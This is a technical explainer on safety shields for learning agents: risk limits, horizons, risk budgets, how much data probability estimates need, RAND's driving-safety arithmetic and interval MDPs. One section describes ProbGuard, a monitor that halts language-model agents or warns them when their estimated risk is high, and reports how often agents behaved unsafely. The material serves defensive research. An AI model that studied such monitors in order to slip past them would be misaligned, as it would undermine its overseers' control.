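The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) took up part of this proposal in a 2022 standard on the assumptions behind safety models for automated driving. The standard drew on RSS among other research, according to Fierce Sensors' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*. It lists the minimum set of reasonably foreseeable behaviours of other road users that such models have to consider.

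IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the idea with the question of whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian to jump into the road at any moment or would rely on experience of what pedestrians usually do. A model that relies on experience keeps traffic moving but offers no protection from the rare pedestrian who does jump. The IEEE working group says the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard also excludes errors in perception and prediction.

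The group's status report for May 2026 lists a 2025 guide to applying the assumptions and a new amendment that covers more scenarios and kinds of road user. The eight companies with a vote include Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, but not Mobileye.

Mobileye uses RSS in commercial products. According to its annual report for 2025, RSS constrains the driving decisions of SuperVision, a system that steers and brakes while the driver keeps watching the road. The company had delivered more than 350,000 of these systems by the end of 2025, and it plans to use RSS in systems that need no attentive driver. SuperVision's record provides little evidence about how well the assumed bounds would hold without supervision, because a human can step in when another driver exceeds them.

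In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must show that it poses no unreasonable risk and monitor their vehicles in service. The rules appear to let manufacturers choose many of the bounds that the inventors of RSS wanted regulators to set.

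Manufacturers could try to estimate the bounds from data. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts the movements of other vehicles, estimates limits on braking and acceleration from recorded traffic instead of using fixed values, partly to reduce excessive caution. Such estimates can account for differences between motorways and city streets, but a driver may still brake harder than anyone in the recordings.

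## Building a probabilistic model and its shield

If the designer knows every transition probability, for instance from long tests on identical parts, the model is a full MDP and the designer can calculate how likely an accident is.

### The least risk within a horizon

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, which nobody can predict while the agent is still learning. Könighofer and colleagues therefore assume the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on. The worst-case shield is built on the same assumption.

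Let xₕ(s) be the least probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps of state s. It is 1 if s itself is unsafe. For a safe state,

x₀(s) = 0

xₕ(s) = min Σ T(s, a, s′) xₕ₋₁(s′), summing over s′ in S and taking the minimum over all actions a.

The sum by itself, written xₕ(s, a), is the risk of taking action a in state s. With a risk limit ε, the shield allows a if

xₕ(s, a) ≤ ε.

A program computes x₁ for every state, uses it to compute x₂, and continues up to the horizon. If the model is too large to compute the risks exactly, upper bounds are enough, because they never understate the risks.

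In cell 4A of the drone example, the worst-case search treated north and east alike because either can end in a crash. The recursion gives them different risks. East leads to a building whichever way the wind blows, so its risk is 1. North leads to a building with probability 1 − p and otherwise to cell 4B, so its risk is (1 − p) + p · xₕ₋₁(4B). If p is 0.99 and the drone can escape from 4B, north has a risk of about 1%.

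For the parcel robot, the calculation starts at the customer's door and works backwards. One step from the door, going forward carries a risk of 0.001. Two steps away, the risk is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001, and k steps away it is 1 − 0.999ᵏ. A whole crossing therefore carries a risk of 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1.0%. This is well within the 5% limit, so unlike the worst-case shield, the probabilistic shield allows the robot onto the ledge. It actually compares the limit with the least risk of the first step, which is 0.2% because the robot can turn back after taking it.

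The designer also has to decide what the 5% covers. If it covers a whole mission of many deliveries, the robot can take at most 51 steps on the ledge, enough for five crossings. A 52nd step would bring the total risk to 5.1%.

### Choosing the horizon

Over an infinite horizon, a probabilistic shield is almost as cautious as a worst-case one, because an agent that never enters the winning region is certain to have an accident eventually. To stay safe forever, the agent must reach that region and remain there.

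Some models have no winning region. If a drone's engine can fail on any step with probability one in a million, the risk over an endless horizon is 1 for every action, so no action meets a limit below 1. Over 1,000 steps, the drone's risk is only 0.1%. By contrast, a robot that has crossed the ledge once can use the road from then on, so its risk from the ledge stays at 1.0% however long the horizon is.

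An infinite horizon also makes the risk harder to compute. As the recursion runs for more steps, its result approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early understates the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses a method that also computes an upper bound.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of a mission, the duration of a battery charge, or the time that a safety procedure such as an emergency landing requires. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) chose a horizon of ten steps, partly because errors in the model accumulate over longer horizons. They also chose it because a short horizon lets the program ignore opponents too far away to reach the agent in time, which makes the model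 much smaller.

But a horizon can be too short. Suppose a one-way tunnel leads to a pit 15 steps from its entrance. A shield with a ten-step horizon calculates zero risk at the entrance and lets the robot in. Five steps later, the pit comes within the horizon, but the robot cannot turn back.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, rule out such cases by assuming the horizon is long enough that whenever an action's long-run risk exceeds the limit, its risk within the horizon does too. They argue that many real hazards fit this assumption. For example, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop will hit it within a bounded time, and a submarine that fails to surface will run out of oxygen. Extending the horizon beyond the necessary length adds computation but does not make the agent safer. If the designer does not know that length, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest increasing the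 horizon until the agent is as safe as required, which is practical only where failures during testing do no harm.

### When no action meets the limit

A probabilistic shield can leave the agent without an allowed action, which a worst-case shield never does as long as its model is correct. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of blowing a drone into a narrow gap and is otherwise harmless. In the gap, even the safest move carries a 50% risk. The action's total risk is 1%, so a shield with a 5% limit allows it. But on average, the drone ends up in the gap once in every 50 attempts, and no move there meets the limit.

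The designer therefore needs a fallback rule for when no action meets the limit. Könighofer and colleagues mention a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, and a rule that allows only the safest action. Brorholt and colleagues' shield instead allows every action whose risk is within a margin κ of the smallest. With κ = 0.05, the drone in the gap could make any move with a risk of up to 55%.

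Taking the safest action fits the recursion best, because the original figure of 1% assumed the drone would make the safest move in the gap. A wider margin lets a learning agent try more actions, but the true risk may then be higher than calculated.

Jansen and colleagues avoided the problem by making the limit relative. Their shield allows an action a if

δ · xₕ(s, a) ≤ the smallest risk of any action in s,

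where δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows everything. At δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the smallest risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something to do.

A relative limit can be too loose in dangerous places and too strict in safe ones. In the gap, where the smallest risk is 50%, a shield with δ = 0.5 would allow a move that is certain to crash. At the depot, the road carries no risk, so the shield would block the ledge for every δ above zero. Heck and colleagues also observed this strictness. In every environment they tested, the agent could avoid all risk, so the relative shield blocked every risky choice, as a worst-case shield would.

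### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues, who introduced the probabilistic shield, tested it in two simulations.

The first was the arcade game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase him. The researchers estimated the ghosts' behaviour by counting how often they turned each way in small mazes, given roughly where Pac-Man was. The shield's model contained the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts but not the dots, which matter only for the score. Leaving out the dots cut the number of states in one maze from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹².

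That was still too many to handle at once, so the program worked on one situation at a time, considered only positions within ten steps, and calculated the risk from each ghost separately before combining the results. The largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core.

Pac-Man gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 for being caught. The table gives average scores and the share of games won over 300 training games.

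| Maze | Ghosts | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Wins, no shield | Wins, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but it hardly helped Pac-Man win against three or four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. Treating the ghosts separately may have made this worse, because the safest way to escape one ghost can lead towards another.

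In the second simulation, a robotic fork-lift truck collected packages in a warehouse and had to avoid other trucks in narrow corridors. The researchers varied how much of the warehouse the shield covered. The truck completed 16% of its runs without a shield, 31% with a shield at only the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with a shield at eight crossings. Shielding more crossings made little further difference, which suggests that a designer can concentrate on the places where collisions are likely.

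These results show that a probabilistic shield can help an agent learn, but they do not establish a limit on the total risk, because the shield evaluates each action as if all later actions will be as safe as possible. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may still cause an accident with high probability.

### Taking the same risk repeatedly

At each step, the shields described so far apply the limit afresh to the next h steps, without counting risks the agent has already run. Brorholt and colleagues leave out past risks to keep the computation manageable.

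*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the consequences with a thought experiment. An agent repeatedly chooses between a cautious action A and a riskier action B. The probability of an accident within four steps must not exceed 10%, and the agent meets this limit if it takes B at most once. Suppose, for example, that B carries a 6% risk each time and A carries none. Taking B once is within the limit, but taking it twice raises the risk to 11.6%, and four times to 21.9%.

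After the agent's first move, the shield could treat B in one of three ways. It could allow B, because the agent can still meet the limit by choosing A from then on. It could allow B only if the agent did not choose it on the first move. Or it could forbid B altogether.

Könighofer and colleagues choose the first option, although they point out that its shield will allow B at every step, so the agent may exceed the limit. They object that the second option counts past risks against the agent even when nothing went wrong, and that shields of this kind tend to be conservative and hard to compute. The third option works here, but in other models it may leave the agent with no allowed action, even though safe policies exist.

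The flaw in the first option can be serious on the ledge. The robot can always head for the nearer end, so the least risk of its next step never exceeds 0.6%. The shield will therefore never stop a robot that walks up and down the ledge, even though that robot has a 63% chance of falling within 1,000 steps. A trained robot has no reason to do this, but one that is exploring at random might.

Whether past risks should count depends on what the limit is for. If an operator has promised that at most one mission in 20 will end in a fall, they have to count every risk from the start of the mission, including those the robot survives. They can ignore past risks if they only want the robot to have a reasonably safe way out at every moment. A limit on falls per mission is much easier to check against accident records.

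Even when a shield guarantees a limit on total risk, it can block more choices if it ignores the agent's history. Heck and colleagues built shields that start out as strict as a worst-case shield and then add choices from an agent's records, one by one, as long as the total risk stays within the limit for every possible agent. In one test, a simulated delivery drone that ignored safety had a 24% risk of crashing, above the 20% limit. A shield that took the drone's history into account allowed 66% of its choices, compared with 24% for a shield without memory and 21% for the worst-case shield. In a task where an agent managed a device's power supply, however, shields without memory often allowed as much as those with it.

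### Keeping a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keep the total within the limit by adding a number q to each state. This is the agent's remaining risk budget, the largest probability of an accident that it may still incur. It starts at the risk limit. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a new budget q(s′) for each possible next state s′, subject to two conditions:

Σ T(s, a, s′) q(s′) ≤ q

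q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′.

Here β(s′) is an upper bound on the minimum risk from s′ over an infinite horizon, and it equals 1 if s′ is unsafe. The first condition means the budget cannot grow on average. Since the budget must be 1 in an unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the starting budget. The second condition prevents the agent from entering a state with too little budget to leave it.

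On the ledge, the robot starts with a budget of 5%. A step forward leads to a fall with probability 0.001, so the budget q′ after a successful step must satisfy 0.001 × 1 + 0.999q′ ≤ 0.05, which means q′ can be at most 4.905%. The robot has about 4.0% left after one crossing and 0.13% after five. A 51st step would barely stay within the total limit, but it would leave the robot on the ledge with a budget of 0.03%, too little even to step back, which carries a risk of 0.1%. The shield therefore closes the ledge after five crossings and sends the robot along the road.

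This shield needs no fallback rule because the two conditions ensure that some action always fits the budget. If the lowest possible risk at the start exceeds the limit, no policy can meet it, and the designer has to relax the limit.

Choosing the budgets in advance also avoids a problem with other shields. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no shield that keeps every agent within the limit and never interferes with an agent that is already safe.

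Suppose chance sends a robot left or right with equal probability, and each side has a harmless path and a fatal shortcut. The risk limit is 50%. A robot that would take the shortcut on only one side is within the limit, but one that would take it on both sides is certain to be destroyed. When a robot on the left chooses the shortcut, the shield cannot determine what it would have done on the right.

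A shield that has access only to the agent's choices so far must rely on an assumption about what the agent would have done on other paths. Heck and colleagues' "optimistic" shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken and intervenes once this total exceeds the allowance. It never blocks an agent that is within the risk limit, but it cannot guarantee that every agent stays within it. Their "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about the paths not taken. This guarantees that the limit is met, but in their experiments the shield allowed little more than a worst-case shield did.

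With a risk budget, the robot must decide before the fork how much risk to allow on each side. It can allow 100% on the left and 0% on the right, or the reverse, but not 100% on both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the least risks are exact, the best policy under their shield earns as much reward as any policy within the risk limit.

They tested the shield in six simulated environments, including a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The shielded agents stayed within the limit during and after training. In most environments, they learned slightly more slowly than agents without a shield. The difference was larger in two environments where the agent had to get past lava with a risk of at most 1%. There, the direct route was too dangerous, and the agent had to discover a safer one.

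The agent also has more to learn, because it must choose both an action and a budget for every possible next state. Goodall and Belardinelli use a simpler scheme that sets a risk limit for each step and keeps the sum of these limits within the total. Dividing the total equally is usually too cautious. In a mission of 100 steps, a 5% total leaves 0.05% for each step, which is half the risk of a single step on the ledge. The robot could never use the ledge, even though five crossings would fit within the total.

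They therefore track the remaining risk budget and deduct only the risk of an accident on the step the agent has just taken, adjusting for its survival. Deducting all the future risk at every step would count the same risks several times.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with the 2025 one in four environments and gave both the exact probabilities. Both met the safety limits, allowing for sampling error, but agents earned more reward with their simpler shield in every environment. In a grid with hidden rewards and bombs, agents scored 26.3 with it and 19.0 with the 2025 shield. The 2025 shield in theory lets an agent earn the best possible reward, but judging by these results, agents find it harder to learn how.

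*ProSh* (2025) extends risk budgets to agents without a known model. This changes the guarantee, because the budget now limits an expected cost that gives less weight to later harm, and the conditions on the budget hold only approximately.

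## How many observations the probabilities need

The parcel robot's shield allowed it to use the ledge because the shield's MDP contained the true slip probability, 0.001. The designer does not know this number and has to estimate it by sending the robot along the ledge and recording whether it slips.

### Why the observed frequency is not enough

The simplest estimate of the slip probability is the observed frequency of slips. This estimate is 0 after 100 slip-free steps, but also after just one, and in both cases the shield lets the agent use the ledge under any risk limit.

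A much more dangerous ledge can also produce 100 steps without a slip. If the slip probability is 0.02, the chance of this is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. Crossing that ledge carries a risk of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, which is more than three times the limit.

The frequency can also be too high. On the real ledge, the robot has a 9.5% chance of slipping at least once in 100 steps. A single slip makes the frequency 0.01 and the estimated risk of a crossing 9.6%, so the shield closes the ledge, although its true risk is 1.0%. After 100 steps, the frequency can only be a multiple of 0.01, so it cannot be close to 0.001. The errors cancel out over many repetitions of the test, but this helps little when the designer has only one record.

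### The exact upper limit

A better approach is to work out which slip probabilities the record makes implausible. A ledge with slip probability p produces n slip-free steps in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit u is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05.

Unless n is very small, u is close to 3/n. After 100 steps without a slip, u is 2.95%, which would mean a 26% risk per crossing.

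For a crossing to meet the 5% risk limit, (1 − u)¹⁰ must be at least 0.95, so u can be at most 0.512%. The number of slip-free steps must therefore satisfy

n ≥ 10 × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 584.04,

which means 585 steps, or between 58 and 59 crossings.

The 5% figure has two unrelated meanings here. It is the risk of falling that the designer tolerates on each crossing, and also the upper bound on the chance that a ledge exceeding the limit passes the 585-step test and misleads the designer. A designer who wants this second chance below 1% needs 898 steps.

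The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that one slip probability applies to the whole ledge. Engineers often have good reason to make the second assumption. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, give the example of a component that fails with the same probability in many different situations. Their method pools the records from all these situations. In their experiments, pooling together with two techniques for discarding irrelevant actions cut the data needed by several orders of magnitude. Without a reason to assume a shared probability, the designer needs separate data for each position. For example, 585 steps taken only on the half of the ledge nearest the depot would not reveal an icy patch near the customer's door.

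The designer also has to fix the length of the test in advance. A test planned at 926 steps can still establish the 5% limit if the robot slips once. But if the designer plans 585 steps and extends the test to 926 only if the robot slips once, a ledge right at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Recent papers on shields often use a looser bound, Hoeffding's inequality. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from a fixed set of recorded transitions. Around each estimated probability they put an interval that extends by

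η = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

in both directions. N is the number of times the record contains the action in that state, and δ is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the interval. They need both ends because the worst case for safety may lie at either one, depending on whether a transition leads towards danger or away from it.

With δ = 0.05 and no slips, η has to shrink to 0.00512 before the shield can allow the robot onto the ledge. This takes about 70,500 steps, 120 times as many as the exact calculation requires. But a robot that slips once in 1,000 steps would slip about 70 times in that many steps. The estimate would then be near 0.001, so the interval would have to be narrower still, and the designer would need about 109,000 steps.

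Hoeffding's inequality requires many observations because its interval has the same width whatever the observed frequency. It allows for as much random variation in a rare slip as in a coin toss. After n observations without a slip, the exact limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but Hoeffding's interval only in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the tolerated slip probability therefore doubles the number of observations needed with the exact limit and quadruples the number needed with Hoeffding's. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter intervals may be possible and say they chose this one for its simplicity.

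The more uncertain transitions a model has, the more confident the designer must be in each interval for all of them to be right at once. Galesloot and colleagues therefore divide δ by the number of transitions. With 1,000 transitions, each gets a δ of 0.00005. Under Hoeffding's inequality, this raises the number of steps for each action from 70,500 to about 202,000. Dividing the 5% in the same way raises the exact requirement from 585 to 1,931. Cutting the chance of error a thousandfold requires only about three times as much data per action, a small increase compared with what a lower risk limit requires.

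### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian designer starts from a prior. If every slip probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, then after n slip-free steps the probability of completing the next ten steps safely is

∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹⁰ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 11),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The expected risk of a crossing is therefore 10/(n + 11), which reaches 5% at n = 189.

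The 189 steps are about a third of the exact requirement because the Bayesian designer has answered an easier question, not because of the prior. The 5% is now the average risk over all the slip probabilities that remain possible. After 189 steps, the designer still believes there is a 38% chance that the ledge's risk exceeds the limit. To be 95% sure that it does not, a Bayesian designer needs 584 steps, one fewer than the exact calculation requires.

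The average is the right quantity for a company that installs robots on many ledges and cares only about the total number of falls, provided the prior matches the ledges. A uniform prior is a poor match because it implies a 91% chance of falling on the first crossing. A designer whose prior is equivalent to one slip in 1,000 earlier steps would open the ledge without collecting any new data.

The table gives the number of slip-free steps for stricter risk limits. The first two columns of results use 95% confidence, and the last uses the expected risk under a uniform prior.

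| Risk limit per crossing | Exact limit | Hoeffding's inequality | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 585 | 70,500 | 189 |
| 1% | 2,981 | 1.8 million | 989 |
| 0.1% | 29,943 | 184 million | 9,989 |

For a single hazard that the designer can test repeatedly, the exact limit is the best default. It needs no prior and requires far less data than Hoeffding's inequality. However, a ledge must be much safer than the risk limit requires to have a good chance of passing. The real ledge, with a risk of just under 1.0% per crossing, meets a 1% limit, but the chance of 2,981 steps on it without a slip is only 5%.

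### Collecting the data is dangerous

Every step of the test exposes the robot to the hazard that the shield is meant to control. At the true slip rate, the robot falls 0.59 times on average in 585 steps and has a 44% chance of falling at least once. The designer has to accept that chance to find out whether the risk of a single crossing is below 5%. Hoeffding's inequality requires 109,000 steps, during which the robot would fall about 109 times.

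Testing a more dangerous ledge causes more falls. On a ledge right at the 5% limit, 585 steps cause three falls on average. The designer can stop at the first fall, but by then the harm has happened. This may be acceptable for a cheap robot over a soft floor, but it is unacceptable where a fall could kill someone.

One alternative is to use existing data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the designer has records from earlier runs or from a simulator. A simulator can supply a million steps without harm, but its programmer sets the slip probability. A simulator is useful when the physics is well understood and the difficulty lies in combining many known effects, but much less useful when the slip probability itself is unknown.

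Data from earlier runs have a different weakness. Galesloot and colleagues use data that an existing policy collected, which they assume is safe. A safe policy tends to avoid dangerous places, so a robot that has always taken the road has no data about the ledge. The standard algorithm they build on, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, copies the old policy wherever an action has too few records. This is sensible, but it means the robot never learns whether it could use the ledge.

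Someone also has to set the threshold below which there are too few records. According to Engelen and colleagues, researchers in this field often set it by hand because the number the theory requires is so large. A hand-set threshold may work well, but it no longer carries the guarantee.

### Deaths on the road

For very rare harms, the number of observations can exceed what any test programme could collect. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the exact formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive

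ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by then.

The figure of 275 million is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure the death rate to within 20%. About 96 people would die over that distance if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for individual components. That standard would lower the minimum to 64 million miles, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass half the time.

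Ten years later, one fleet has reached this scale. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put the total at more than 220 million three months earlier, so at that pace the fleet passed 275 million in July.

This does not settle the question about deaths, because Waymo's published comparison counts them together with serious injuries. For this combined category, the company reports 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, since the 95% upper limit for a count of three is below eight. Serious injuries are common enough to be measured well over 271 million miles, but at the national rate human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that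 distance.

Most of these miles came from carrying passengers, so the evidence arrived after the cars were in service. Kalra and Paddock had predicted that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Waymo uses its crash record as a retrospective check and uses other methods to decide whether new software is ready.

The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's (2025) mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes this point while agreeing with RAND's conclusion. Waymo is now on the sixth generation of its driving system. Its cars have also driven under limited conditions. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed out that the cars are restricted to urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo notes that its present cities have no appreciable snowfall.

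### Models learned from the logs of AI agents

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as operating an appliance. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the detailed logs these agents leave to estimate the risk of an accident while an agent is running.

The system first reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. It then counts how often one combination of facts follows another. In the example, 184 recorded transitions began with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, and 31 of them ended with the stove on, giving an estimated probability of 16.8%. Even with 184 records, the 95% interval around this estimate runs from roughly 12% to 23%.

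The result is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices. It describes what this agent usually does in this environment, so the designer cannot use it to determine how safe the agent could be if it acted differently. During operation, the system looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If the probability is below a threshold, the system either halts the agent or adds a warning to its instructions.

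Wang and colleagues collected 30 runs for each household task and each driving scenario. They calculate that estimating the probability of an accident to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving, and between 530 and 100,000 for the household tasks. Hoeffding's inequality also gives 185 runs for a margin of 0.1. That margin is wide, since an estimate of zero would be compatible with an accident in one run out of ten. An exact calculation at the same confidence level shows that 30 runs without an accident rule out only accident probabilities above 9.5% per run.

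The requirements differ because Wang and colleagues treat unseen transitions differently in the two settings. For the household tasks, they add one imaginary observation to every transition that could occur, so that none has a probability of zero. After 100 slip-free steps on the ledge, this method would give a slip probability of 1/102 and a crossing risk of 9.4%, close to the 9.0% that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would calculate.

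For driving, the same method would have required an impractical amount of data. The system records the car's state ten times a second, but more than 99.9% of the records show no change from the previous one. Some changes have a probability below 0.00001 per record, which is less than once in about three hours of driving. A log of tens of thousands of records can therefore contain hardly any information about the events that matter. Wang and colleagues went back to plain frequencies for driving, so they assumed that a transition missing from the logs never happens.

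The monitor still worked in experiments. Without it, the household agent behaved unsafely in 41% of runs and completed 59% of its tasks. With warnings at the strictest threshold, unsafe runs fell to 14% and completed tasks to 48%. Halting the agent at the same threshold cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but it also cut completed tasks to 10%. In the driving tests, the monitor warned before every violation at the most lenient threshold and raised no false alarms on safe drives. At the middle threshold, it raised false alarms on 75% of safe drives.

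These results are less surprising given how often the household agent failed. At a rate of 41%, 30 runs contain about 12 accidents, which is enough to learn the common types of failure. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. If a better agent caused an accident once in 1,000 runs, 30 logs would have a 97% chance of containing no accidents, leaving a monitor that relied on plain frequencies with none to learn from.

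## Taking the worst case over the probabilities the data allow

A designer with some data knows more than the transition graph but not the exact probabilities. An interval MDP represents this knowledge as a lower and an upper bound on each transition's probability. The designer then calculates risk as if an opponent chose the most harmful probabilities within those bounds. The result is close to that of the worst-case game when the intervals are wide and to that of an ordinary MDP when they are narrow.

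### Intervals from counts

If the robot slips three times in 1,000 steps on the ledge, the observed frequency is 0.3%, which would give each crossing a 3.0% risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace the frequency with a Clopper–Pearson interval, the two-sided version of the exact limit. At 95% confidence, the interval's upper end is the slip probability at which three or fewer slips would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the one at which three or more slips would have that chance. The interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. At the upper end, a crossing carries a risk of 8.4%, so a shield with a 5% limit keeps the ledge closed, whereas it would open the ledge if it used the observed frequency.

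The two-sided version needs somewhat more data because only half of the permitted error applies to the upper end. A robot that never slips must complete 720 steps before the shield allows it to use the ledge, compared with 585 under the one-sided limit.

The guarantee holds only if the intervals for all of the model's many transitions are right. If 100 independent intervals are each right with 95% probability, the chance that all of them are right is only 0.6%. Errors can also do more harm than their number suggests, because a learning agent searches for actions with high rewards. If the interval for one dangerous shortcut is too low, the shield may allow the shortcut, and the agent is likely to find it.

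The remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. A designer who accepts a total error δ over ψ transitions therefore allows each interval an error of

τ = δ / ψ.

All the intervals are then correct at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ, even if their errors are dependent. Errors for outcomes of the same action usually are, because the outcomes' frequencies must add up to 1.

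If the designer does not know the graph, any state might follow any action, so ψ is the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues test on several environments, including a grid with 225 cells and five actions. A move there normally ends in one of at most five cells, so the true graph has roughly 5,600 transitions. Without the graph, the designer must allow for 253,125. Each interval's share of the error is then 45 times smaller, but this raises the data requirement by only about 30%.

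Unseen transitions are harder to handle, because no amount of data can prove that an outcome is impossible. When the graph is unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that every real transition has at least some minimum probability. If the lower ends of the intervals for all the outcomes seen add up to more than 1 minus that minimum, any unseen outcome would have a probability below the minimum, so they can rule it out.

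For example, if 100 steps on the ledge all end further along, the lower end of the range for advancing is 96.4%, so an unseen outcome could have a probability of up to 3.6%. If every possible outcome is assumed to have a probability of at least 1%, 368 such steps are enough to rule out any other outcome. This conclusion would be wrong on the real ledge, where slips happen less often than the assumed minimum.

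### The opponent's choice

Each round of the calculation has three moves. The agent picks an action, the opponent picks probabilities for its outcomes from within the intervals, and chance then draws the outcome. In the worst-case game, by contrast, the opponent picks the outcome itself. The recursion for the least risk within h steps becomes

xₕ(s) = min max Σ p(s′) xₕ₋₁(s′), summing over s′ in S.

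The minimum is over all actions a. The maximum is over all probabilities p that add up to 1 and lie within the intervals for s and a. The starting values are the same as for an ordinary MDP.

Suilen and colleagues describe a quick way to find the maximum. The program first sets every outcome's probability to its lower bound. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous outcome and raising each one to its upper bound before moving to the next.

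Suppose a step can end in a fall, a stumble or an advance. For each outcome, the table shows the risk that remains afterwards and three descriptions of the outcome's probability: its interval, a point estimate and the value the opponent chooses.

| Outcome | Remaining risk | Interval | Point estimate | Opponent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 1 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Stumble | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
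| Advance | 0.01 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to distribute. The fall takes 0.05 of this and the stumble takes 0.3. The last 0.05 goes to the advance. The risk of the step is

0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.1355,

or 13.6%. With the point estimates, it is 7.7%. Under a 10% limit, a shield built on the point estimates allows the step and a shield built on the intervals blocks it. About half of the difference comes from the stumble, which is not an accident in itself but makes one more likely.

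By starting with the least dangerous outcome, the program can also find the lowest risk that fits the data, which is 2.9%. The step may therefore be well within the limit, but there are not enough data to show it.

The opponent's choice depends on which outcomes are more dangerous. If a stumble left the robot safer than an advance, with a remaining risk of 0.005, the opponent would keep the probability of a stumble at its lower bound of 0.1 and raise the probability of an advance to 0.85. The worst case can therefore use the upper end of an interval in one model and the lower end of the same interval in another.

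Interval MDPs are one kind of robust MDP. In lecture notes also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) traces robust MDPs to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The set of possible probabilities in a robust MDP can have any shape. It might limit the total error over all outcomes of an action, or consist of a short list of candidate environments.

In an interval MDP, the opponent chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. This independence, called rectangularity, lets the program solve one small problem at a time. Without it, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known efficient method works for every model.

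Independence can also make the opponent unrealistically strong. Suppose the wind blows east with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and otherwise west. A drone has to cross two cells, and it crashes if the wind blows east in the first or west in the second. If the probability of an east wind is the same in both cells, the risk of a crash is at most 79%. An independent opponent can set that probability to 0.7 in the first cell and 0.3 in the second, which raises the risk to 91%.

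The opponent can also change the probabilities each time the agent returns to a state, although the slip rate of a real ledge may be constant. Suilen and colleagues cite a proof that the worst fixed probabilities are as bad as the worst changing ones over an unlimited horizon if the choices are independent.

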